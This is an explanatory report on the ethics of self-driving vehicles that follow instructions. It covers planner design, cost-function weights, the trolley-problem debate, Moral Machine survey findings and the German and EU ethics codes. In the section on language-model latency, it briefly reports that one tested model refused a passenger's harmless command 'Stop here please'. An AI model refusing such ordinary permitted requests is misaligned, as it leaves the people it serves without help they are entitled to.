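# Ethical decisions by self-driving vehicles that follow instructions

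## How a self-driving vehicle turns an instruction into movement

A self-driving vehicle's software does all the driving within set operating limits, without needing a human driver to supervise it. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed the vehicle to drive itself. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

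Some cars on sale nearly meet the definition of a self-driving vehicle. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as a mode in which the car can steer, brake and choose lanes all the way to a destination while a human driver watches the road, ready to take over. The driver remains responsible, but the software has much in common with the software in driverless cars, so evidence about it is still useful.

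An instruction is any request or order given to the vehicle, such as a passenger's choice of destination, a speed cap set by the taxi company, a police officer's raised hand or a posted speed limit. Most of the time the vehicle can follow all of them without endangering anyone. An ethical problem arises when following one would put someone at risk. Even an ordinary remark like "take me to the station, I'm late" can create this problem, because "I'm late" is a request to go faster, and other people on the road bear part of the added risk.

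### From a sentence to a steering angle

Different parts of the software handle the two halves of the instruction. The station, as the destination, goes to a route planner much like the one in a satnav. *Planning component design*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a planner that computes a route from the map without choosing the exact lane.

Before a vehicle can act on a remark such as "I'm late", a system has to turn it into numbers. *LLM4AD* (2024) describes one such system, Talk2Drive, which researchers fitted to a Lexus. A language model receives the passenger's words and writes a short command that sets a new target speed and a new look-ahead distance, which is how far along the path the steering aims. One check then rejects badly formed commands, and another rejects values outside fixed bounds, such as a speed above the limit or a move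 to the left from the leftmost lane.

The driving itself runs in stages, which Nebot and Berrio Perez set out in their classical order:

- **Sensing** gathers raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and the software matches these data to a map to work out where the vehicle is.
- **Perception** turns the data into objects with positions and speeds: a cyclist here, a van there.
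- **Prediction** forecasts where each of them will go over the next several seconds.
- **Planning** produces a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at each point.
- **Control** converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking.

Most of the ethical decisions happen in the planner, the part of the software that generates possible trajectories and picks one. Autoware splits this work into behaviour planning, which handles decisions such as whether to change lanes or enter a junction, and motion planning, which shapes the trajectory. The trajectory is typically ten seconds long, with a point every tenth of a second. A separate step then validates it. The late passenger's higher target speed is an input to planning, but it does not affect the module that stops the car at a red light.

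The vehicle follows only the first moments of a ten-second plan before computing another, because nearby road users, such as cyclists, keep moving. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes a driving system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, reports that producing a plan takes 99 milliseconds, against a typical requirement of 100, or about ten plans a second. Control runs faster still. *ZeloS* (2025) reports average cycles of about 38 milliseconds for planning and 5 for control on a research vehicle in Karlsruhe, though the vehicle was delivering a chain of office to a stage rather than driving in city traffic.

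Language models are far slower than that. Talk2Drive's model took between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds to answer, and *LLM4AD* rules it out for emergency braking. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested the same system with four language models and thirty spoken commands. Three models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds from speech to action, though one of them refused the command "Stop here please". The fourth, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 17.5 seconds for the language step alone and once took 103 seconds. Newer models have replaced all four, but in August 2026 Waymo still described models of this type as too slow for real-time control. In designs like Talk2Drive, the passenger's words therefore change the settings that faster software uses to drive the vehicle.

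Sometimes a vehicle has no acceptable plan, for example because a sensor fails or because snow starts to fall and the car's operating limits exclude snow. The vehicle must then reach a safe stop, a stable stopped state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. Autoware includes a module that stops the car before it leaves the lanes within its operating limits. For faults, the design calls for emergency braking, a moderate stop or pulling over to the shoulder, depending on how serious the fault is. Some of these stops can still create risk, because vehicles behind a car stopped in a live lane, possibly including an ambulance, have to get round it.

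### Two designs for the same job

In a modular system, engineers build the stages separately and write much of the planner by hand. Suppose the instruction is to turn right and a pedestrian is crossing the side road. A rule-based behaviour planner checks the instruction against the traffic lights and the pedestrian's presence, and delays the turn. An engineer can later find the rule that caused the delay.

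The drawback is the number of rules. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that the range of possible situations is practically endless, and that engineers may spend years adding special cases that human drivers handle without thinking. The connections between stages also cause problems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a perception module can score well on object detection but do little to help the planner that depends on it.

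An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into driving actions. A driving model (researchers call it a vision-language-action model) is an end-to-end system that also accepts spoken or written instructions. The network usually learns first to copy recorded human driving. It is then trained on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated, with rewards for outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother speed.

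Such a network has no separate planner to delay the turn, so it has to learn from data when to follow an instruction, when to delay and when to override. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeDriveVLA* why that is hard. Every recording combines two decisions, whether the instruction is safe to follow now and how to move given the answer, but the network is trained only on the resulting movement. Two similar views of a road, with the same instruction to change lanes, may be followed by an immediate lane change in one recording and a wait in the other. The models they tested did badly when the instruction conflicted with the scene. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto has already put a driving model of this kind into customers' cars, and NVIDIA is bringing its own to the Mercedes-Benz CLA.

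Tesla defends the end-to-end design partly on ethical grounds. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company gave up its modular software because "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. His example, in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, is a puddle that a car can avoid by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. People do this sensibly every day, although nobody has a good rule for it. Elluswamy concludes that a network trained on human driving picks up human values.

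Nebot and Berrio Perez say that imitation also tends to reproduce "human-style biases", and they look to the second phase of training to correct them. But somebody has to choose what that phase rewards and how much a safety margin counts against a smooth ride, so the problem of codifying values has moved from the planner to the reward.

Waymo objects on grounds of reliability. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo therefore follows its network with a separate validation layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer is also AI-based, so an outsider could not read it like a rulebook.

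End-to-end and modular designs are closer than their marketing suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that fuses sensor data and a slow one that interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead. Both feed a third component that generates trajectories, and training signals run through the whole system. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that "end-to-end" refers to how a system is trained and does not specify its architecture. NVIDIA sells an end-to-end network together with a safety-certified perception and planning system. When judging a particular vehicle, it is more useful to know whether anything outside the network can stop a bad plan, and who decided what counts as bad, than to know which label the design carries.

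### What engineers settle in advance

A planner usually compares trajectories with a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory penalty points, and chooses the one with the lowest score. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a trajectory gets points for straying from its lane, missing the target speed, steering sharply, accelerating hard and risking a collision, though the planner blends the better candidates instead of choosing one. Each item has a weight that sets how much it counts. If lost time has a high weight and collision risk a low one, the car will squeeze past a cyclist where it would otherwise have waited.

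Engineers typically tune these weights by trial before the vehicle goes into service, then keep them fixed. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let the passenger change some of them through a language model. When the passenger says "Please be quick", the model proposes new weights on a ten-point scale and describes the change in everyday words. The change takes effect only if the passenger agrees. A very large penalty for trajectories with more than a 5% probability of collision stays fixed. Below that threshold, the model can change the weight on collision risk with the passenger's agreement but without the cyclist's. So far the system has driven only in simulation.

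Some weights affect the planner's choice more than others. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes tests in which engineers changed one weight at a time. When they halved the weight on progress, the planner kept its original choice of trajectory in only 69% of cases. Changing most of the other weights made little difference, and the planner kept its choice more than 90% of the time. Progress was also the largest item in the score in 94% of the plans made while the vehicle was moving. These results come from one planner, but they suggest that the weight on progress deserves as much scrutiny as anything labelled safety.

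Manufacturers and researchers bundle such settings into driving styles. *PlannerForge* (2026), a tool for testing planners, works with a planner that has thirteen named weights and offers presets including Comfort, Sporty and Safety. The Safety preset sets the weights on obstacles and predicted movements to their maximum, which implies that the other presets set them lower. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, through Hurry to Mad Max. Tesla decides in advance what a profile such as Hurry means. Drivers choose a profile but can no longer set their own maximum speed, according to *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* (Larry's World).

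In *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas*, Loro (2016) argues that programmers can be expected to weigh moral principles because they have months to do so, while a startled human driver has half a second. Loro adds that a network that learns its own rules from data still reflects some valuation of the people around the vehicle, even if no engineer can state it.

### The child behind the parked van

Suppose a car is taking its passenger to the station along a street with parked vehicles on one side and oncoming traffic on the other. The passenger has asked it to hurry. A child steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead.

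Until that moment the sensors may have had no view of the child. The perception system now has to detect a person, and the planner has to replace its current trajectory with one that brakes, steers or does both. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, used almost the same case to explain to Understanding AI why the company keeps a fast component, saying "Milliseconds really matter." A language model like the one in Talk2Drive would still be generating its answer. Whether braking is enough depends heavily on the car's speed, which was set before anyone could see the child. Autoware has a module that slows the car where someone could emerge from behind a large vehicle. Someone decided in advance how much the module slows the car and whether an instruction to "hurry" may reduce that effect.

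Public debate has mostly approached such scenes through the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In her example, a runaway tram is heading for five people, and the driver can steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Foot wanted a case simple enough to separate moral principles that occur together in ordinary life, above all the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Self-driving vehicles seemed to make the case real, because their software carries out a choice that someone made beforehand and can be asked to justify. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* gives the road version, in which a bicycle suddenly enters the car's lane and the car can hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic.

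The comparison fits a dilemma case, in which every available action harms someone and the vehicle's action determines who is harmed, but it fits the rest of driving badly. The tram driver knows exactly who will die on each track, and the story begins too late for anyone to have slowed down. Loro, who also imagines a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, points out that a slower car could simply have braked. He thinks fatal dilemmas are probably uncommon, though he admits that figures are scarce. The example of the child and the van is a dilemma case only if the car is going too fast to stop and every way round the child endangers someone else.

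Safety, fairness and accountability are relevant to what the car should do and what its makers should have done earlier. Safety means keeping the total risk to everyone on the road low, where risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Fairness concerns how that risk is divided among people, and whether some face more of it for others' convenience. Accountability means that an identifiable person or company can explain a decision and answer for it.

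Safety, fairness and accountability can each conflict with the others on this street. Swerving round the child might lower the total risk but unfairly shift what remains onto an oncoming driver who had no part in the hurry. Safety conflicts with accountability if an end-to-end network brakes earlier than any hand-written planner, perhaps because it has picked up some cue under the van, but its makers cannot say what the cue was or when it will fail. Fairness and accountability can conflict over the car's speed. A single fixed speed for passing parked vans is easy to check after a crash, but it leaves more of the risk on streets where small children play. Varying the speed by street could even out that risk, but it would make it much harder for an investigator to establish how fast the car should have been going on this one.

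## Choosing the values the vehicle will follow

A company that decides how much its car slows beside a parked van needs a source for its priorities. It could ask the public, adopt a code written by experts, or program the car to do what the law requires and leave the rest to its engineers. Researchers know most about the public's views, because millions of people have answered questions about whom a self-driving car should save.

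### Cars that people praise but would not buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys that asked a total of 1,928 Americans whether a car should kill its own passenger to save pedestrians.

In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked for the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), respondents gave a median answer of 85. But approval depended on the number of lives at stake, and averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. The child behind the parked van is one pedestrian, so on these figures most people would not want the car to kill its passenger to save the child.

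Respondents were less keen on self-sacrificing cars for themselves. In one survey, they imagined riding with a relative in a car that would sacrifice them both to save 10 or 20 pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as moral on balance, but their median likelihood of buying the car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them and kill the pedestrians. In another survey, they divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that killed its passenger to save 10 people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for buying it themselves.

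Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which people seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, yet each person has a reason to ride in a car that protects its passenger. Governments often solve such problems by regulation, such as by requiring vaccination before a child starts school. But respondents' support for a law that enforced sacrificing a passenger averaged below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when the sacrifice would save ten people. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it.

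The researchers conclude that regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some region and self-driving cars would kill 200. A rule that makes cars sacrifice their passengers would save 5 more a year. If the rule puts off buyers and delays the switch by a year, 800 more people would die, and the rule would take 160 years to save that many.

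That calculation depends on people doing what they said they would in a 2015 survey, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes to a subject this new may not last. The survey's question about buying a vehicle also fits today's driverless taxis poorly, because passengers do not buy them and may never learn how the vehicles rank passengers against pedestrians. The operator chooses the vehicle and has its own reasons to worry about what happens to people outside it.

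### Forty million choices

The same three researchers then joined a much larger study. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes a website that collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. In a typical scenario, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, usually for thirteen scenarios in a session.

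The site varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- pedestrians crossing legally or illegally
- high or low social status
- fit or unfit
- women or men
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the site randomly varied several of these factors at once, the team could estimate how much each one mattered with the others averaged out. They measured a factor's effect as the probability of sparing characters on one side of it minus the probability of sparing those on the other. For age the difference was 0.49, which means that in a choice between a young group and an old one, the young were spared about 75% of the time.

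Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. The characters they spared most often were a baby, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The team then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents favoured the young much less. The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Its respondents favoured the young, women and fit people more strongly than the others did, and favoured humans over pets less strongly. Respondents' age, sex,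 income, education, politics and religion made almost no difference to their answers.

Preferences also varied with national circumstances. People in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, and people in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status. A carmaker that followed all these preferences might have to change its software at the border between Germany and France. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a recent book on regulating such dilemmas, Hölzer (2025) asks whether respecting cultural differences would mean building a version for each country.

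### How far to trust the answers

The Moral Machine's sample was not random, because visitors chose to go to the site. Awad and colleagues accept that it may not match any country's population, but say it is probably closer to the internet-connected people who would be early users of driverless cars. They are somewhat reassured that the answers match cultural differences other researchers had already measured. This makes it unlikely that the clusters are noise, but it does not show what a representative sample of Indonesians, for example, would choose.

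Visitors are also told exactly who everyone in the scenarios is and who will die. The team admits that this is technologically unrealistic but says it was necessary to keep the study manageable. A real planner has only laser points, pixels and a probability that they belong to a person. Hölzer notes that current systems cannot reliably detect age, sex or social status, and cannot always count the people in a group. Such a system could not reliably apply a preference for executives over homeless people.

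A more damaging criticism is that visitors who thought a car should ignore age altogether could not choose that option. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, repeated a simpler version of the study with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them an extra option, to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those with the extra option chose equal treatment. When the groups were children and elderly people, about 80% of those with the extra option chose it.

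In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues (2020) object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. Two of the options were to "kill" one group and save the other, while the third was to "treat the lives" of both equally, with no mention of killing. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated some of this and ran a second study in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it, including 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for status. But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, a large drop for a change in wording.

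The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data. After finishing the dilemmas, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The most common answer on gender, fitness and status was equal treatment, although the same users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas. On age, they still clearly favoured the young. However, each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices they had just made, so a slider that started near "save the young" may well have stayed near it. The team found the same pattern among users who had moved a given slider, which only partly answers this objection.

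The methods agree that gender, fitness and status should not count, but they disagree about age. They also agree on saving more lives over fewer, though this is now disputed. Hölzer suspects that the book under review reversed a key figure from Bigman and Gray's second study, and that 81.6% of respondents there wanted equal treatment regardless of the number of lives. This seems unlikely, because Bigman and Gray write that the results differed substantially from their first study only on people who break the law. In the first study, according to the Moral Machine team, the number of lives was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer.

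Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to language models, which some driving systems now use to interpret instructions. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested 52 models. The larger models came fairly close to human preferences, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones, and many models put more weight on particular principles than people do. Like the original experiment, this one forces a choice in each dilemma. It also measures what a model writes, which may differ from how a driving model behaves on the road.

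Even a perfect survey would measure only what people prefer. Bigman and Gray point out that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should be racist. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) describes the criticism of the philosopher John Harris, who thinks that life-and-death decisions should come from slow legal and moral deliberation and not from gut reactions to cartoons.

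The Moral Machine team agrees that public preferences should not be the main arbiter, but gives practical reasons for collecting them. People will refuse to use a car if they find its priorities intolerable, and a government that decides not to favour children should be ready for the outcry when a car kills one.

Some philosophers want public opinion to play a larger role. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who wrote the book that Hölzer reviews, would first remove bias from survey answers, for example by always offering an equality option, and then favour policies that fit both the corrected answers and established moral theories. Hölzer objects that they never explain how to balance the answers against the theories when the two conflict. This gap is serious because a carmaker would most need the method in those cases. Opinion data are more useful as a warning of which choices a company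 will have to defend in public.

### Whether dilemma cases deserve the attention

Many philosophers doubt that it helps to start by asking whom a car should kill, a question all these surveys assume a carmaker needs to settle. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, find three differences between programming a car and deciding at a tram switch. The person at the switch decides alone and on the spot, while many people program a car, long in advance and for whole classes of situation. The tram story also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, and its outcomes are certain.

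Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, adds that trolley cases rest on assumptions that are hard to reconcile, since the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to choose whom to hit. Himmelreich also thinks the cases lead people to look for a moral answer when they need a political one. People who disagree about ethics still have to share the road, so they need a procedure for settling on rules more than proof that one side is right.

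Himmelreich, writing for a general audience, calls extreme situations "a distraction" and would look instead at ordinary driving, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. Ordinary situations matter because there are so many of them, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each car in a fleet of 3,000 passes 200 parked vans a day, which makes 219 million passes a year for the fleet. If, once in every 20 million passes, a child steps out too close for the car to stop, this happens about eleven times a year. The fleet's rule for how fast to pass a van applies to all 219 million passes and largely determines how hard the cars hit those eleven children. A rule about whom to sacrifice would apply only to the few of those eleven cases in which the car could still steer towards somebody else.

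The objection also has an engineering version. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues from vehicle dynamics that in practically every such case the car's best option is to brake as hard as it can. Tyres have limited grip, so a car that uses some of it to swerve has less left for braking. Hölzer also recommends braking over evasive action as the default. If they are right, the software faces no dilemma in the case of the child and the van and only has to decide how early and how hard to brake.

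Other writers defend the use of trolley problems. Bonnefon and colleagues point out that with millions of cars on the road, even very unlikely events will happen, and that software needs some response to them. A car that always brakes in its lane also follows a policy about whom to hit. The fullest defence is the philosopher Geoff Keeling's article *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, which Nyholm calls powerful. Keeling replies to the claims that such cases will never happen and that people who use them focus on the wrong question, and gives an account of how simplified cases can still inform the ethics of real ones.

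Nyholm, who helped to start the criticism, now takes a middle position and thinks the comparison is useful even where it fails, because listing the differences shows what matters on real roads. An example Nyholm recalls supports this. In 1996 the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance that someone had to program either always to put speed first, even if it would run into pedestrians, or never to do so. The case is artificial, and Kamm thinks real self-driving cars differ from it in important ways, but it isolates the question of how much danger to others one person's urgency can justify. The late passenger on the way to the station raises a milder form of the same question.

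The disagreement is about whether a principle drawn from cases where deaths are certain still holds when the planner has only probabilities. Sometimes it does. If a passenger's life should count no more than a pedestrian's in a dilemma case, it is hard to see why the passenger's safety should count for more when the car chooses how much room to leave a cyclist. But an engineer cannot use a dilemma case to decide whether the car should pass the van at 20 or 30 km/h. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, complain that accident scenarios have dominated a subject that also includes how such cars should interact with human drivers. The evidence here suggests that a company should put most of its effort into ordinary driving and use dilemma cases to check that its priorities are consistent.

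### The German rules

Germany wrote the first official code. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a commission of fourteen people, led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the heads of a motoring club and a consumer federation, and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules, five of which directly concern the values the car should follow.

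Rule 2 puts the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations. It allows the authorities to license automated vehicles only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls "a positive balance of risks". Regulators can use this test to judge a whole fleet, but it is less useful for deciding how to drive on a particular street. Any speed above a crawl trades some safety for time, so no car follows the rule literally, which would mean giving no weight to the late passenger's hurry.

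**Rule 5** requires designers to prevent dilemmas from arising by every available means, including better sensors and brakes, limits on where the vehicle operates, warnings to people at risk and "intelligent" road infrastructure. The vehicle should drive defensively, anticipate trouble and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. Of the rules, this one applies most directly to the parked van, and it applies before anyone has seen the child.

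**Rule 7** ranks human life above animals and property. The commission knew that this could lead to worse harm in some cases, since damage to a road tanker might cause an oil spill and damage to a power line might black out a city. It adopted the rule anyway because it preferred a simple priority that engineers can program now, and that prevents harm in most accidents, to a better one that they cannot program yet. On the station street, the rule means the car should scrape along the van or wreck its own bodywork if that keeps it from hitting the child.

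In Rule 8, the commission says that nobody can fully standardise a decision between one human life and another, or program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. It compares the software with a human driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several. The driver acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable, because a court looks back at the particular circumstances, whereas a programmer has to decide beforehand and in general terms. The commission also worries about the passenger's autonomy, and gives the example of a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to go over the cliff to save them, but in an automated car somebody else would have made that choice for the passenger.

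Rule 8 gives reasons to question a formula but no guidance on what the car should do without one. The software will still do something in the last second, even if it only brakes in a straight line. The rule's most practical suggestion is a public agency to study such accidents systematically and pass on the lessons.

Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents. It bans distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and offsetting victims against one another. Under the rule, "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable", but the people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

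### Counting injuries without offsetting victims

Rule 9 seems to contradict itself, because it forbids offsetting victims against one another but permits programs that reduce the number of injuries. Such a program will sometimes injure one person where another program would have injured three, which looks like offsetting.

The ban comes from a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down part of a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so treats them as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission follows the ruling but argues that programming a car differs, since the programmer does not yet know who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure", it was in everyone's interest when the programmer wrote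 it, including that of the person it later kills. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which protects everybody but harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

The argument works only if the condition holds, and on real roads it may not. Suppose 500,000 people in a town mostly walk and another 500,000 mostly ride in cars. If the cars are programmed always to brake in their lane, 8 walkers and 2 riders die each year. If they are programmed to minimise casualties, 3 walkers and 3 riders die. A walker's yearly risk of death falls from 16 in a million to 6 in a million, but a rider's rises from 4 in a million to 6 in a million. The second program saves four lives a year but fails the commission's test because it increases the risk to riders. Hardly any change to a planner would lower everyone's risk by the same amount, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid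 most of what it appears to allow.

The commission permits a policy chosen in advance but forbids sacrificing a particular person in an emergency. In a self-driving car, the same code sets the policy and carries out the sacrifice. Code that a programmer sees as reducing risk in next year's statistics can also steer the car into someone whose family will see that as a sacrifice.

The commission's members did not reach full consensus on this question, and the commission asks for further study. It suggests that the answer may change when several people are already in imminent danger and the only decision left is how many to save, in which case it seems reasonable to save as many as possible.

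Even so, the suggestion gives engineers some guidance. If the child and an adult are both in the car's path, steering slightly to spare one of them affects only people the car already threatens, while swerving into the oncoming lane endangers a driver who was safe. The commission's reasoning supports the slight steering far better than the swerve.

The last sentence of rule 9 is hard to apply. The late passenger has a part in creating the traffic risk, while a person on the pavement presumably does not. The oncoming driver is also using a car, so the rule may not protect that driver. The child has walked into the road, and the commission does not say whether that counts as taking part. The commission also says that nobody can require a car's user to give up their own life for others, which makes it hard to both protect the passenger and spare the bystander.

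Surveys differ on whether rule 9 conflicts with public opinion. Awad and colleagues find strong support for rule 7 but say that rule 9's ban on age distinctions clashes with people's wish to save children. Bigman and Gray cite the same ban as an example of the equality that most people want. Software that ignores age may still protect children less well because, as Hölzer observes, their small size makes them harder for sensors to detect. Slowing down near a playground takes account of age, but rule 9 does not forbid it because it happens long before a crash is unavoidable.

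### Later codes and existing law

A European Commission expert group that included Bonnefon published twenty recommendations in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). The group declined to prescribe what a car should do in a dilemma. It holds that a car's behaviour in an unavoidable crash can be acceptable if it results from how the car distributes risk all the time, and if that distribution aims at safer roads and more equality between kinds of road user. Pedestrians and cyclists now suffer more than their share of harm, so the group wants developers to correct the imbalance, for instance by making cars drive more cautiously around them.

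This approach partly avoids the puzzle in rule 9, because the car never switches from ordinary driving to a separate program for choosing victims. It also takes a side, which the German commission avoided doing. If the aim is to reduce an existing inequality, a program that helps pedestrians more than riders may be good, and the invented town's casualty-minimising software has a better chance of passing. The group did not say how much extra risk a passenger should accept to protect a cyclist, so engineers still have to choose the amount.

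Existing law only partly settles which values a vehicle should follow. Traffic law covers most ordinary driving but was never a complete guide to exceptions. *According to Whose Morals?* (2025), by legal and engineering researchers in Hungary, describes the European Union's AI Act as a law about procedure. The Act requires transparency, human oversight and accountability without setting moral priorities, and these requirements apply to cars mostly indirectly, through the rules for approving vehicles. The article's claim that nobody can translate moral preferences into a formal specification goes too far, since every cost function already contains one, good or bad. Its proposal for a public set of principles is easier to accept, because people on the street could then at least find out what the weights in that function are meant to achieve.

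The Chinese legal analysis *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025) draws on the right to life in China's Civil Code and on German constitutional rulings to argue that a machine may never weigh one life against another, and that humans must remain the ultimate decision-makers. In a driverless car, nobody can decide during the emergency, so humans have to exercise control through the design. The article acknowledges this, saying that manufacturers must program how the car handles such conflicts beforehand and disclose it to regulators and users. This is one scholarly argument about what Chinese law implies, and the article reports that there is no consensus on which rule to apply.

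A company building a vehicle can start with what the law forbids, then adopt the priorities on which the codes agree, and use surveys to find the decisions that will need the most public explanation. The codes agree on putting people before property, preventing emergencies by driving cautiously, and taking particular care around people without a vehicle body to protect them. The company should write down every remaining choice and its reasons, since no source settles those choices. In the case of the child behind the parked van, the most important of them is how fast the car drives past.

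| Source | What it settles for the parked van | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues | Most respondents would not have the car kill its passenger to save one child | Risks short of certain death, and the car's speed |
| Moral Machine, by Awad and colleagues | Respondents who have to choose would save the child before an adult | Whether age should count at all |
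| Bigman and Gray | Most respondents would have the car ignore the child's age | Whom to protect when one life is at stake on each side |
| German rule 2 | The fleet must do less harm than human drivers | How to divide the remaining risk on this street |
| German rule 5 | The car should approach the van cautiously enough to make a dilemma unlikely | How slow that is |
| German rule 7 | The car should damage the van or itself to avoid injuring the child | How much risk of injury to the passenger is acceptable in doing so |
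| German rule 8 | No formula for trading the child's life against the oncoming driver's is beyond question | What the software should do instead |
| German rule 9 | The child's age may not count, and the car may not sacrifice an uninvolved bystander | Whether to minimise the number of injuries, and who counts as uninvolved |
| EU expert group | The car should limit risk throughout the drive, with extra care for pedestrians | How much weight the extra care should have |
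| EU AI Act | Developers need transparency and human oversight, mostly through vehicle approval rules | Every moral priority |

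## Deciding when to follow a passenger and when to refuse

A vehicle whose makers have settled its values still has to apply them to whatever its passengers say. It can carry out a request now, carry it out once that is safe, or override it. The words alone rarely show which response is right. Xie and colleagues give the example of "increase the speed to 15 m/s" (54 km/h), which is harmless on an open highway but dangerous while a pedestrian is crossing. Other everyday requests depend on the scene in the same way:

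| Request | Carry out now | Carry out when safe | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Change lanes now" | The next lane is empty | A car in the next lane will be past in three seconds | The next lane carries oncoming traffic |
| "Go faster" | The road is clear and the car is below the limit | A pedestrian is still crossing ahead | The car is already at the limit |
| "Open the door" | The car has stopped and nobody is passing | The car has stopped but a cyclist is about to pass | The car is moving |

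Fixed rules can handle a few requests without any judgement about traffic. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software, the system blocks the doors and boot from opening while the car is moving, whatever the language model decides. The model still has to explain the refusal politely and suggest an alternative, such as stopping first. Some passengers will give dangerous instructions on purpose, so the most serious limits should not depend on the wording of a request.

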